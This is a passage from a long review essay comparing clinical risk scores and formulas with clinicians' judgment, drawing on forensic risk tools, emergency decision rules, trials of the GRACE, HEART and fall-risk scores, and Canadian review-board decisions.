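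These clinicians had no stake in the result. In American hearings on whether to confine someone indefinitely as a sexually violent predator, evaluators work for one side or the other, and Murrie and colleagues (2009) found intraclass correlations of only 0.58 to 0.64. The same items and manual may therefore produce different scores for reasons that better training would not remove.

Reliability also depends on the kind of item. *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* tested the HCR-20, a structured professional judgment tool with 20 items covering a patient's history, current mental state and future circumstances. Two trained raters worked from the same detailed files. Their reliability was 0.70 or better on eight of the ten historical items, but between 0.01 and 0.54 on the items about the future, such as how well the patient's plans will work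 out.

Published reliability figures are therefore best read as showing how reliable a score can be under good conditions. The Chinese nurses show that staff in routine care can come close to those conditions, but their hospital gave them 19 hours of training and retested them every quarter.

### The case for formulas

A reliable score can still predict worse than a clinician. The American psychologist Paul Meehl opened the modern debate in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared a clinician's overall judgment with a formula as ways of combining information about a person. He found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counted, that compared the two on outcomes such as success in training, reoffending and recovery from psychosis. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better.

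Meehl's distinction concerns how people combine information, not how they collect it. A formula may include an interviewer's rating of a patient, as long as it always treats that rating the same way. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl returned to the question with 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and reached the same conclusion.

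*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis of studies comparing the two methods on predictions about human health and behavior. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In roughly half, neither had a clear lead. The advantage didn't depend on the clinicians' experience or on the type of judgment. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, although many practitioners regard the interview as their greatest strength. A later synthesis of 67 mental-health studies found a 13% advantage for statistical methods in its most rigorous group of studies.

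A large medical study can find that a score and physicians predict about equally well. Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995), in *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, predicted whether seriously ill patients at five American hospitals would survive 180 days, using the diagnosis, age, 11 physiological measurements and a few other facts. They tested the model on 4,028 patients against estimates from the patients' own physicians. The model and the physicians each had a 78% chance of giving a randomly chosen survivor better odds than a randomly chosen non-survivor, a measure known as the area under the ROC curve. The model was slightly better calibrated: its percentages were closer to the actual survival rates.

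Combining the model with the physicians' estimates raised the figure from 0.78 to 0.82. The physicians must have known something that was missing from the model, even though it must have used some of the facts better than they did. That was a reason to give physicians the model's estimates, which the SUPPORT project later did in a trial.

### The case from emergency medicine

Emergency physicians have more decision aids than almost anyone, and some doubt that the aids help. *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment* (Schriger, Elder and Cooper, 2017) reviewed every research article in *Annals of Emergency Medicine* from 1998 to 2015 and found 171 that evaluated an aid, from a single laboratory test to a formal rule. Forty of these used existing databases, so the researchers couldn't ask what a physician would have thought. Of the other 131,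 only 15 compared the aid with unaided judgment.

Schriger and colleagues found six more comparisons elsewhere, for a total of 21. The decision aid did better than physicians in two, physicians did clearly better in six, and most of the rest were even. ACEP Now's *Published Clinical Decision Aids May Lack Validation* (2018) identifies the two successful aids as a neural network for chest pain, which was too unwieldy for general use, and the Canadian C-Spine Rule, which helps decide who needs a scan for a neck injury.

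Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, took a wider sample of 31 studies, mostly of blood clots, throat infections and fractures. They counted both missed diagnoses and how many patients each method cleared, since a rule that sends everyone for a scan will miss nobody. In 36 of 46 comparisons, the rule and the clinician missed a similar proportion of diagnoses. In two the rule missed fewer but raised more false alarms, and in eight it missed more. No rule beat clinicians on both measures. But in nine of the 36 comparisons with similar proportions of missed diagnoses, the rule cleared more patients, which is an improvement because it spares people a scan without missing more disease.

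Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the differences between doctors and rules to the threshold each uses for calling a patient positive. One of their studies covered 607 emergency patients who might have had a clot in the lung. The doctors' judgment identified 54% of the patients with clots and correctly cleared 76% of those without. The Wells score, a common rule for lung clots, identified 79% but cleared only 57% when researchers called any score below 2 low risk. When they raised the limit to include scores of up to 4, the rule identified 59% and cleared 78%, almost the same as the doctors. Most of the rule's advantage in finding clots at the lower cut-off therefore came from classifying more patients as at risk.

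One of the rules' two clear wins over physicians also comes partly from greater caution. *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (Morgenstern, 2023) reports that the Canadian C-Spine Rule caught every important neck injury and cleared 44% of uninjured patients, while physicians caught 92% and cleared 54%. Morgenstern, an emergency physician, points out that the researchers counted a patient as low risk whenever the physician put the chance of injury below 5%. With a stricter limit, physicians would have caught more injuries and cleared fewer people. The rule was still somewhat better overall at telling injured patients from uninjured ones.

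Some clinical rules do worse than physicians' own judgment. Morgenstern reports that in children with head injuries, physicians did better than three well-known rules, two of which would have at least doubled the number of scans while missing more injuries. *When do clinical decision rules improve patient care*, a 2013 editorial, advised skilled clinicians to consider abandoning two rules for lung clots because clinicians' overall impression did better.

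Flaws in these studies could make the rules look better or worse than they are. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Researchers who applied a rule afterward may often have known the patient's diagnosis, which would favor the rule. Morgenstern suspects that people who develop rules are slow to publish unflattering comparisons. On the other hand, ACEP Now acknowledges that some of the ties may reflect poor study design, and a small study can easily miss a real advantage.

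### Why the two literatures disagree

The two literatures disagree partly because they treat ties differently, and ties are very common in both. Physicians clearly won six of Schriger's 21 comparisons (29%), while clinicians clearly won 6% to 16% in the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues. This difference is real but smaller than the opposing claims suggest. When a formula only ties with a psychologist who would otherwise spend hours on a file, the formula is the better choice because it saves that time. An emergency doctor has to examine the patient anyway, so a rule that only ties adds a form to fill in. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* accordingly treats superiority to unaided judgment as the standard that diagnostic rules should meet.

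Feedback probably matters too. An emergency doctor who suspects a broken ankle sees the X-ray within hours and can learn from a wrong guess. A psychologist who predicts that a prisoner will reoffend may wait years to learn the outcome, or never learn it. Such missing feedback would explain why experience did not help the clinicians in the meta-analysis. Emergency doctors may also not learn what happens to patients they send home, who may return to a different hospital.

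Clinicians and formulas also don't always have the same information. In many psychological studies, both worked from the same test results, but an emergency doctor sees the patient and learns much that no rule records, such as skin color or a worried parent's account. This extra information can't be the whole explanation, because statistical models also tended to outperform clinicians who could collect whatever they wanted, and their advantage was larger when clinicians had information from interviews. More information helps only if it is relevant and the clinician gives it the right weight.

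In the emergency studies, clinicians using "unaided" judgment often had some help. In 33 of the 46 comparisons that Sanders and colleagues reviewed, they had a structured form for collecting data, which could include the rule's own items. A doctor who has just recorded a patient's heart rate, recent surgery and previous clots is less likely to forget any of them. Part of a score's benefit may come from acting as a checklist, and these studies counted that benefit as part of clinical judgment. Doctors also learn rules over time. Morgenstern guesses that the Ottawa ankle rule, a guide to who needs an X-ray, is now so familiar that doctors' judgment would match it if researchers repeated the early comparisons.

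Some scores include the doctor's overall impression, or gestalt. The Wells score gives three points if the doctor thinks a lung clot is more likely than any other diagnosis, and Morgenstern says the result almost always depends on that item. The study of 607 patients compared the Wells score with "clinical judgment", which was the doctor's answer to essentially the same question. A close result was likely because the score already included nearly the same judgment. Other rules start from a list of factors that experienced doctors consider important, and then drop the less predictive ones. Morgenstern argues that it is hard for such a rule to beat the judgment it came from. Meehl's work suggests how it still could, because a formula applies the same weights every time, unlike a tired doctor.

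A clinician can notice a rare fact that should override a formula's prediction. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts, with high confidence, that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. No formula can list every such fact, and many of them come up in emergency departments. But clinicians may find exceptions too often, and set aside a good formula because of details that have little bearing on the outcome.

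### Whether overrides improve predictions

We can use overrides to test directly whether clinicians know which unusual facts about a patient justify departing from a score. If they do, their adjusted predictions should be more accurate than the original scores.

In the Canadian study of the Static-99, the clinicians failed this test. They overrode the score in 30 of the 91 cases with enough information to tell, raising the risk category 17 times and lowering it 13 times. The researchers followed the men for an average of 3.7 years, during which 18% were investigated by police, charged or convicted for a new sexual offense. Each step up in the original risk category was associated with a 1.87-fold increase in the rate of reoffending, compared with a 1.62-fold increase for the adjusted category. Adding the adjusted ratings to a model that already contained the original ones did not significantly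 improve it.

Only 18 men reoffended, so the fall from 1.87 to 1.62 could be chance. There is stronger evidence that clinicians gained no detectable accuracy by changing a third of the ratings. Several other studies of the Static-99 and similar tools have found that overrides made predictions worse. Hanson and colleagues (2007) found that supervising officers disagreed about when an override was appropriate, and that their overrides slightly reduced accuracy. Accuracy improved when officers instead adjusted the score using a second structured list of risk factors.

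In the HCR-20 study of 100 forensic patients, raters' final judgments predicted violence after release better than the summed item scores did, and still added to the prediction after the researchers controlled for those totals. Raters could judge a patient to be high risk because of a single item they considered critical, however low the total. The two raters' final judgments agreed for 35 of the 50 patients they both assessed (weighted kappa 0.61) and never differed by more than one category.

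However, judgment was compared with a different kind of score in each case. The designers of the Static-99 chose its items for their statistical relationship to reoffending and set rules for combining them. Researchers use the HCR-20 total for convenience. It weights all items equally, nobody had fitted those weights to outcomes, and it predicted violence less well in this sample than in some earlier ones. The raters were also trained researchers who had detailed files and no caseload. Their success supports judgment made after a careful review of every item, which is different from a busy clinician's decision to move a patient up a category.

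An override can also change the outcome used to judge it. If a clinician raises a man's risk rating and the authorities supervise him more closely as a result, the supervision may keep him from reoffending, and the override will look like a mistake. The same problem affects a high score that leads to supervision. Researchers can avoid it only if they know what people did in response to each prediction, and few studies of accuracy record that.

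### Accuracy without use

These studies also don't show whether clinicians use a score at all. In *Conceptualizations of clinical decision-making*, a review of emergency care for older patients, 13 of 21 studies of clinical judgment found that decision aids improved diagnostic accuracy, four found no difference and four found a decline. Even the favorable results show only what an aid can do in a study. *Methodologic Standards for the Development of Clinical Decision Rules in Emergency Medicine* notes that very few rules have been put into practice and shown to change it, and that patients and physicians can resist even a valid and reliable rule.

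The GAF could count as evidence in a disability claim even though its reliability was doubtful. In many of the comparisons that Sanders and colleagues collected, researchers calculated the rule's result themselves from data the doctor had recorded, so the doctor may never have seen the result.

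## Trials that gave clinicians a score or took one away

Some randomized trials gave scores to clinicians who had none, and others took scores away from staff who had filled them in for years. In most of these trials, patients did about as well without the score as with it.

That result may mean that staff ignored the score, that they read it and found it supported what they already meant to do, or that they changed a patient's care because of it and the new care didn't help. To tell these apart, researchers need process measures, which record what staff did, such as the drugs they prescribed or the scans they ordered. If care changed but outcomes didn't, the new care is probably the problem. If neither changed, staff either ignored the score or didn't need it, and researchers have to find out whether staff saw it in time and what they would have done without it.

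### Survival estimates for seriously ill patients

The SUPPORT project, whose model predicted six-month survival about as well as physicians did, later tested whether the predictions improved care. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reports that the project first spent two years observing 4,301 patients at five American teaching hospitals and found many shortcomings in their care. Only 47% of physicians knew when their patients preferred to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Physicians wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death, and 38% of the patients who died had spent at least ten days in intensive care.

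The controlled trial then enrolled another 4,804 patients. Connors and colleagues randomized physicians by specialty group, so those in the same specialty were in the same arm. For 2,652 patients, the physicians received estimates of the chance of survival for every day up to six months, the likely result of CPR, and disability at two months. A specially trained nurse also met repeatedly with the patient, family and staff to learn what the patient wanted, explain the likely outcome and encourage pain control. The other 2,152 patients received usual care.

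| Outcome | Adjusted ratio, intervention to usual care (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Do-not-resuscitate orders, and how early physicians wrote them | 1.02 (0.90 to 1.15) |
| Physician knew of the patient's wish to avoid resuscitation | 1.22 (0.99 to 1.49) |
| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or comatose before death | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07) |
| Level of reported pain | 1.15 (1.00 to 1.33) |
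| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 (0.99 to 1.12) |

Every interval includes a ratio of 1, which means no difference. Physicians may have learned a little more about their patients' wishes, but they did not act differently. Even conversations about CPR were hardly more common with the intervention (40%) than without it (37%).

Most of these outcomes are process measures, so SUPPORT shows that the decisions themselves stayed the same, not that good decisions were followed by useless treatment. The estimates gave physicians new information, since adding them to the physicians' own predictions had improved accuracy, but that information may not have mattered for the decision. A physician who would continue intensive treatment at a 40% chance of survival might well continue it at 25%, which is consistent with the treatment-threshold model.

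The result surprised many people, and critics tried to explain it. *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* (Lynn, DeVries and colleagues, 2000) sorted the published explanations into eleven groups. Three concerned the trial's design. Critics argued that the choice of patients was biased against finding an effect, that the researchers needed better outcome measures, or that the intervention needed more years at each hospital or an earlier start with each patient. Five concerned delivery. Critics argued that staff had not carried out the intervention as designed, that physicians could too easily ignore the nurses, or that the intervention was too polite, presented information badly, or neglected primary care physicians.

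In the last three explanations, critics questioned the trial's goal. Some said usual care had no serious flaws to correct, and others said the trial had wrongly reduced resuscitation to a yes-or-no choice. The most radical critics argued that improving one patient's decisions at a time was the wrong way to improve how seriously ill people fare in hospital.

Lynn and colleagues examined the first ten explanations and left the eleventh to a companion paper. They agreed that some of the ten raised important concerns but found that none adequately explained the failure. Several members of the group, including Lynn, had worked on SUPPORT, so they knew the trial unusually well but were also judging criticism of their own work. Rejecting the explanations one at a time does not rule out that several smaller problems together made the intervention fail. The claim that usual care was fine is the easiest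 to dismiss, because the first two years of observation had found problems with it.

Connors and colleagues concluded that better communication might not be enough to change established practices, and called for "more proactive and forceful measures". On that view, hospital routines move patients toward intensive care unless someone intervenes, and a better forecast alone does not change that.

### The GRACE score in Australia

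The GRACE score estimates a patient's risk of dying after an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina). Staff calculate it from age, heart rate, blood pressure, kidney function, signs of heart failure, the electrocardiogram, any cardiac arrest, and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. American, European and Australian guidelines recommend using such scores to help decide who should have invasive treatment, which usually starts with coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries using a thin tube.

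*Objective risk assessment vs standard care for acute coronary syndromes* (Gullick, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that lower-risk patients receive the recommended treatments more often than higher-risk patients do, apparently because doctors underestimate the danger from the disease and overestimate the danger from procedures. Cardiologists had good reason to want the score because it could correct both errors.

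The Australian trial, known as AGRIS, randomized 24 hospitals. Twelve used a paper form that combined GRACE with a score for bleeding risk and linked the result to treatment recommendations, and twelve continued as before. The researchers enrolled 2,318 patients but stopped early, after four and a half years, when an interim analysis showed they were unlikely to find a difference. The main outcome measured the care patients received. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Australian GRACE Risk Intervention Study* (2019), it covered high-risk patients who left hospital alive, 716 in the score group and 687 in the other, and awarded up to three points in total for early invasive treatment, at least four of five recommended drugs, and referral to cardiac rehabilitation.

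High-risk patients were no more likely to receive all three at the hospitals with the score. Heart attacks and deaths within a year did not differ either. But across all patients, 92% had invasive treatment at the hospitals with the score, compared with 84% elsewhere (adjusted odds ratio 2.26, 95% confidence interval 1.30 to 3.96).

The score's values are unlikely to explain the increase, because it included younger patients at lower risk, for whom the score gives less reason for invasive treatment. Filling in the form may have encouraged angiography whatever the result. One head of department told interviewers that he had ordered his registrars to complete it and thought this made them readier to push for an angiogram. Virginia Apgar hoped that scoring would similarly lead to closer attention in the delivery room. Differences in local practice could also have contributed to the increase,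 since there were only 12 hospitals in each group.

### What happened to the forms

Gullick and colleagues interviewed 16 doctors, nurses and study coordinators at five of the 12 score hospitals, and analyzed the interviews without knowing the trial's results. To count as an active site, a hospital had to complete the form for 90% of a sample of patients in at least one month. All 12 did so, but over the whole trial the form was missing for an average of 41% of these patients.

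Whether the forms were filled in depended heavily on who was working. A trainee at one hospital estimated that about 75% of patients had a form at first, 30% after the first group of junior doctors rotated out, and at most 20% after the next group left. Emergency departments, where the score would have been most useful, generally refused to fill in the forms. Their doctors said they had no time, and some preferred scores from their own specialty. At one hospital, a doctor looking for the forms in the emergency department found them under a mannequin. At another, the head of cardiology didn't know that the project had started.

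The trial's rules required clinical staff to fill in the form and barred study coordinators from putting the score into use. Coordinators filled it in themselves anyway or recruited nurses to do so, because each hospital had to supply at least nine forms a month. Several hospitals treated nine as the target, though the researchers wanted a form for every patient. Some staff filled in forms retrospectively, too late for the score to affect early treatment.

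Gullick and colleagues describe this as a gap between care as practiced and care as documented. When a hospital officially adopts a tool, its care looks standardized to outsiders, while doctors remain free to decide case by case. This pattern fits Meyer and Rowan's concept of decoupling. The staff, however, were helping a research project meet its quota, not trying to impress regulators, and many regarded the score as a temporary part of that project.

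Doctors at smaller hospitals without full angiography services still cited the score when asking larger hospitals to accept a patient, and one trainee said that an objective measure strengthened the argument. Some doctors were surprised by how high the score showed a patient's risk to be. But few interviewees thought it had changed treatment, and one nurse said it had only validated what the team already did. The interviews may give too favorable a picture, because two of the hospitals with the lowest completion rates declined to take part.

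The null result in AGRIS therefore has two explanations. Many doctors never had a score to act on, and the score was redundant for about a third of the patients, who had the type of heart attack that calls for immediate angiography whatever their score.

### The same score in England

An English trial avoided both problems. In *Effectiveness of GRACE risk score in patients admitted to hospital*, Gale, Stocken and colleagues (2023) excluded patients whose heart attacks called for immediate angiography. They randomized 42 hospitals, grouped into 38 clusters, either to use the score and its associated guidelines or to continue standard care, and enrolled 3,050 patients. Only six of the 1,440 patients in the score group had no GRACE score in the research records.

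The researchers checked 11 recommended forms of care. Patients in the score group received 77.3% of those they were eligible for, and patients in the other group received 75.3% (odds ratio 1.16, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.92). Within a year, 34.0% of the score group and 36.2% of the other group had died of cardiovascular disease or had another heart attack, new heart failure or a cardiovascular readmission (hazard ratio 0.89, 0.68 to 1.16). The intervals are wide because the hospitals differed a good deal, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

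Some of the 11 items left little room for improvement, such as aspirin, which about 95% of eligible patients in both groups received. Angiography within 24 hours, which the guidelines reserved for patients at higher risk, left much more. Only 12.9% of eligible patients in the score group had it, against 11.9% with standard care. Gale and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have overridden the score's prompt, and that physicians may have doubted whether such early angiography helps. Physicians with that doubt could have accepted that a patient was at high risk and still disagreed about what to do. A shortage of angiography slots could also explain the figures.

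The largest apparent effect was on referral to cardiac rehabilitation. In the score group, 66% of patients were referred, compared with 52% in the other group, but the interval again included no difference (odds ratio 2.48, 0.92 to 6.68).

In a later analysis, *Effectiveness of the GRACE risk score according to troponin elevation*, Gale, Stocken and colleagues (2025) found that the score's effect on recommended care was greater in patients with raised troponin than in those without (ratio of the two odds ratios 1.52, 1.16 to 2.00). Yet the effect was not statistically significant in either group alone, and cardiovascular events over two years didn't fall. AGRIS had the opposite pattern, with more recommended care for patients whose troponin was normal. Gale and colleagues point out that AGRIS enrolled such patients only if they had other warning signs, which might explain the conflict. It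 might also be due to chance, since the English researchers had compared several subgroups.

*Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain in the Emergency Department* (Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues, 2017) reports a Dutch trial of a score meant to reduce care. The HEART score gives emergency patients with chest pain up to two points each for their history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, and a low total supports sending the patient home early. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts with usual care and the hospitals switch to the score one after another in random order. Among 3,648 patients at nine hospitals, using the score was safe. Serious cardiac events within six weeks were 1.3 percentage points less common with it, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 2.1 points. But early discharges did not rise significantly,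 because physicians were reluctant to forgo admission and further tests for patients with low scores. Physicians have much more to fear from sending home a patient with a missed heart attack than from ordering an unnecessary test.

### Fall-risk scores

Nurses in many hospitals and nursing homes score each patient's risk of falling. Accuracy studies are a poor guide to whether these scores help, because acting on a high score can prevent the fall it predicted (the treatment paradox). Meyer, Köpke and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting the risk of falling*, noted that researchers could not ethically ask staff to withhold precautions to measure accuracy properly. They also noted that a German national guideline discouraged the scores, but a survey showed their use was increasing. No rigorous trial had yet tested whether the scores prevented falls.

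*Comparison of a fall risk assessment tool with nurses' judgement alone* (Meyer, Köpke and colleagues, 2009) reported a trial in 58 nursing homes in and around Hamburg, with 1,125 residents who could walk. Staff at every home attended a session of 60 to 90 minutes on preventing falls. The researchers then randomized half the homes to score residents every month with the Downton Index, which covers previous falls, medication, sensory and limb problems, mental state and gait. The other homes used no score. In the homes with the score, 52% of residents fell at least once, compared with 53% in the homes without it, a difference of −0.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −10.3 to 8.9). Residents fell 1,016 times in the homes with the score and 1,014 times in the homes without it.

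The process measures were also similar. Among residents who hadn't used them before, 28 in the scored homes and 30 in the others started using hip protectors, and 43 and 46, respectively, started using walking aids. By these two measures, the score apparently did not change what the nurses did. It was probably redundant, because all the nurses had just learned about the risk factors, and when half the residents fall in a year, precautions make sense for nearly everyone. Missing forms are a less likely reason, since staff had completed the score monthly.

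Meyer and colleagues estimated that the scoring took 475 hours of nursing time, or about 50 minutes per resident, and cost roughly €10,500. They concluded that nurses should avoid such tools. A modest benefit is still possible, because the trial's confidence interval includes a reduction of ten percentage points, but it is less plausible because precautions did not change.

### Taking the score away

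Two Australian trials removed scores that staff already used. *Falls risk score removal does not impact inpatient falls* (Jellett, Williams and colleagues, 2020) reports a ten-month stepped-wedge trial on 20 wards. Staff stopped filling in the screening score but kept a full assessment of each patient's risk factors and a section for planning precautions. The rate of falls without the score was 0.84 times the rate with it (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.05). The ratio for falls with serious injury was 0.90, but the interval of 0.26 to 3.09 is too wide to show whether removal was safe in that respect. Staff reported saving 36 seconds of paperwork per patient, or 100 hours per 10,000 patients.

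*Divesting from a Scored Hospital Fall Risk Assessment Tool (FRAT)* (Morris, Haines and colleagues, 2021) reports the second trial, which covered ten private hospitals and 123,176 bed days (a bed day is one patient in a bed for one day). Five hospitals kept a ten-point score, while clinicians at the other five used their own judgment to choose precautions from a checklist. This was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that removing the score would not increase falls by more than a set margin. An advisory group of stakeholders had set the margin at two additional falls per 1,000 bed days.

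Hospitals with the score had 3.84 falls per 1,000 bed days, and hospitals without it had 3.11. After adjustment for each hospital's earlier fall rate, hospitals without the score had 0.59 fewer falls per 1,000 bed days (95% confidence interval, 1.61 fewer to 0.42 more). The original margin was generous because it allowed two additional falls, an increase of about half. But the result also met stricter margins of one additional fall and a 25% increase in the rate.

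The apparent reduction in falls is less convincing. An alternative analysis put the adjusted rate ratio at 0.78 (0.64 to 0.95), which on its own would suggest that the score did harm. However, the hospitals that dropped the score had younger patients, with average ages from about 51 to 67, compared with 61 to 73 at the hospitals that kept it. Clinicians who stopped scoring were also trained in the new procedure, and training may itself prevent falls. In the meta-analysis *Interventions to reduce falls in hospitals*, Morris, Webster and colleagues (2022) found that education was the only type of intervention with a significant effect, reducing the rate of falls by 30% (rate ratio 0.70, 0.51 to 0.96).

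PEDro, a database of physiotherapy trials, gives Morris and colleagues' trial 4 out of 10, partly because the groups differed at the start and because staff and assessors knew which procedure each hospital used. The 2022 meta-analysis instead rated both removal trials as having a low risk of bias, but several of its authors had run them. The results are at least consistent, since patients in both trials and in the German one didn't fall noticeably more often without the score.

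Both Australian trials removed the number but kept a list of things to consider or do, so none of this shows that nurses can do without structure. If much of a score's value lies in its use as a checklist, staff in these trials kept most of that value. Morris and colleagues also hoped to measure the time saved, but gave up after a few attempts because clinicians might work differently if they knew they were being timed.

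### What guidelines advised

*Hospital falls clinical practice guidelines* (McKercher, Peiris and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 guidelines. Half still recommended some form of screening at admission, but only guidelines from before 2011 recommended scored tools. Recent ones advised against using these tools routinely, because all older hospital patients are at high risk and a low score can wrongly reassure staff. A global guideline from 2022 stated that scoring takes valuable time without reducing falls. The trials reinforced a change already underway. The German guideline had discouraged scoring before any of the trials, and British guidance had opposed it by 2013.

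Advice on pressure ulcers, the skin injuries that patients can develop from lying or sitting too long, has been slower to change. The main trial, ULCER, randomized 1,231 patients on the medical and cancer wards of a large hospital to be assessed by nurses using the Waterlow score, a simpler screening tool called Ramstadius, or judgment alone. WoundReference reports that new ulcers developed in 7.5% of the Waterlow group, 5.4% of the Ramstadius group and 6.8% of the judgment group. Compared with judgment, the risk ratio was 1.10 for Waterlow (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.81) and 0.79 for Ramstadius (0.46 to 1.35).

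A smaller trial tested the Braden score, another common tool. Patients whose nurses had training and used the score developed about as many ulcers as those whose nurses had training alone (risk ratio 0.97, interval 0.53 to 1.77). Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, found only these two relevant trials and noted that many international guidelines recommend a risk tool. The trials recorded so few ulcers that their intervals include both a useful reduction and a substantial increase, so they don't prove the guidelines wrong. Guideline writers could reasonably ask for a larger trial before abandoning the scores, but they have no good trial evidence that the scores prevent ulcers.

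### Trials in which care changed

Staff sometimes act on a score without making patients better off. Barker, Morello and colleagues (2016) randomized 24 wards at six Australian hospitals to usual care or to a program that combined a fall-risk score with six precautions, including warning signs, low beds and alarms. Nurses on the program wards changed their practice, but falls did not become less common. This may be because the precautions do not prevent falls. When Morris and colleagues pooled trials of alarms, sensors and similar devices, the rate of falls was, if anything, higher with them (rate ratio 1.22, 0.84 to 1.78). If the precautions were ineffective, the program would be an example of means–ends decoupling, in which people carry out a practice that does not achieve its purpose.

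The Dutch anesthesiology trial with 79 physicians had a similar result. Physicians in one group saw each patient's predicted risk of nausea after surgery on a screen, without treatment advice. They gave about twice as many preventive drugs as their colleagues, and the increase was larger for patients at higher risk, which suggests they were using the predictions. Nausea was still about equally common in the two groups, so a researcher who looked only at outcomes would have wrongly concluded that the physicians had ignored the score.

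The Canadian C-Spine Rule for neck injuries did better. *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2009) covered 11,824 patients at 12 emergency departments. Six departments introduced the rule with teaching, a hospital policy and a reminder on the scan request form. The share of patients they scanned fell from 61.7% to 53.3%, while at the other six it rose from 52.8% to 58.9%. The researchers found no missed fractures.

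It helped that this rule recommended an action and that doctors saw it while making the decision. Most of the scans were also unnecessary, so care had room to improve. But a reminder at the right moment is not always enough. Gullick and colleagues note that in a study of a Canadian rule for head scans, doctors complied poorly when they were particularly busy.

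## Case records and interviews: what was scored, what was decided, and the reasons clinicians give

In the trials of scores, staff knew that researchers were studying them. Tribunal files and hospital databases cover decisions, often thousands, that people made in the ordinary course of their work. These records show which scores staff recorded and what happened next, but seldom why. To learn the reasons, researchers have to ask clinicians, whose answers also have weaknesses as evidence.

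### Canadian review boards

When a Canadian court finds someone not criminally responsible for an offense because of a mental disorder, a provincial review board usually takes over the case. In most cases, the board decides at least once a year whether the person stays in hospital, lives in the community under conditions or goes free. In the years these studies cover, the board had to choose the least restrictive suitable option and could detain people only if they posed a real risk of serious harm. The law did not specify how to estimate that risk.

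Researchers had built tools to assess the risk of violence, including the HCR-20, a structured list of 20 items, and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), an actuarial tool. The VRAG's designers studied more than 600 offenders with mental disorders and kept the 12 facts that best predicted violent reoffending, such as age at the time of the offense.

Hilton and Simmons (2001) studied decisions about moving Ontario patients out of maximum security. VRAG scores were often already in the files, but *Dynamic and Static Factors Associated with Discharge Dispositions* (Crocker, Nicholls and colleagues, 2014) reports that they were not associated with the board's decisions or the clinicians' recommendations. The senior clinician's testimony was the best predictor of a decision, and patients' physical attractiveness was also associated with transfer.

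If decisions and VRAG scores both tracked the risk of violence, they should have matched to some extent even if the clinicians never opened the file. They didn't match, so the clinicians were evidently going by something else. They had one good reason to, since the VRAG's items are facts about the past that treatment cannot change, and the score therefore can't show whether a patient has become ready to move. It can still show that one patient started from a much higher risk than another.

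A much larger study by Wilson, Crocker and colleagues (2015), *The Use of Risk and Need Factors in Forensic Mental Health Decision-Making*, covered 6,743 hearings in three provinces. The hearings were for 1,794 people whom courts had found not criminally responsible between 2000 and 2005. Clinicians had completed a risk measure for only 17% of the hearings (the HCR-20 for 8% and the VRAG for 9%), so the board had no score to consider at the rest.

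Wilson and colleagues also checked whether the individual items were mentioned, with or without the tool. On average, expert reports mentioned 8.6 of the HCR-20's 20 items and 5.1 of the VRAG's 12, and the boards' written reasons mentioned 7.4 and 4.4. Some items were mentioned almost every time and others hardly ever.

| HCR-20 item | Mentioned in expert report | Mentioned in board's reasons |
|---|---|---|
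| Major mental illness | 92% | 90% |
| Previous violence | 77% | 86% |
| Lack of insight | 73% | 72% |
| Substance use problems | 69% | 57% |
| Employment problems | 37% | 17% |
| Lack of personal support | 14% | 15% |
| Unfeasible plans | 11% | 8% |
| Psychopathy | 14% | 3% |

It is odd that support and workable plans went unmentioned, since a board would want to know about both before sending someone home. Some items may have been left out because they didn't apply to the patient, but an earlier Quebec study, which Wilson and colleagues cite, suggests that this doesn't fully explain the omissions. Researchers in that study judged that 72% of patients had previously failed under supervision, but the subject came up in 41% of the hearings and 29% of the boards' reasons.

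A board's written reasons are also an imperfect guide to what influenced its decision. The board writes them to justify the decision, sometimes with the press watching, and may mention a factor that had no influence or omit one that did. Crocker and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the facts of the same hearings with their outcomes. A violent act since the last hearing lowered the odds of conditional discharge rather than detention by about three quarters. The more HCR-20 clinical items, such as active symptoms, the documents described as present, the lower the odds of release. The boards therefore responded to much of what the HCR-20 covers, usually without using it.

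The boards also responded to the seriousness of the offense, which a formula would have left out. People who had committed more serious offenses were less likely to be released, and this effect did not fade over the years of the study. Yet meta-analyses find no link between the seriousness of that offense and reoffending, and in this group the people with the most serious offenses were the least likely to reoffend. Crocker and colleagues suggest that the boards felt public pressure. The legal test was the risk the person posed, though a board might answer that the public's confidence is part of its job.

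When clinicians did present a structured tool, the odds of conditional discharge rather than detention were 43% higher (95% confidence interval 8% to 90%). The tool might have reassured the board, or clinicians who had already decided to recommend release might have added a formal assessment because they expected to have to defend the recommendation. Crocker and colleagues consider both explanations but can't tell which is right, because they recorded whether a tool was presented but not its score.

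### Why later decisions tracked the score

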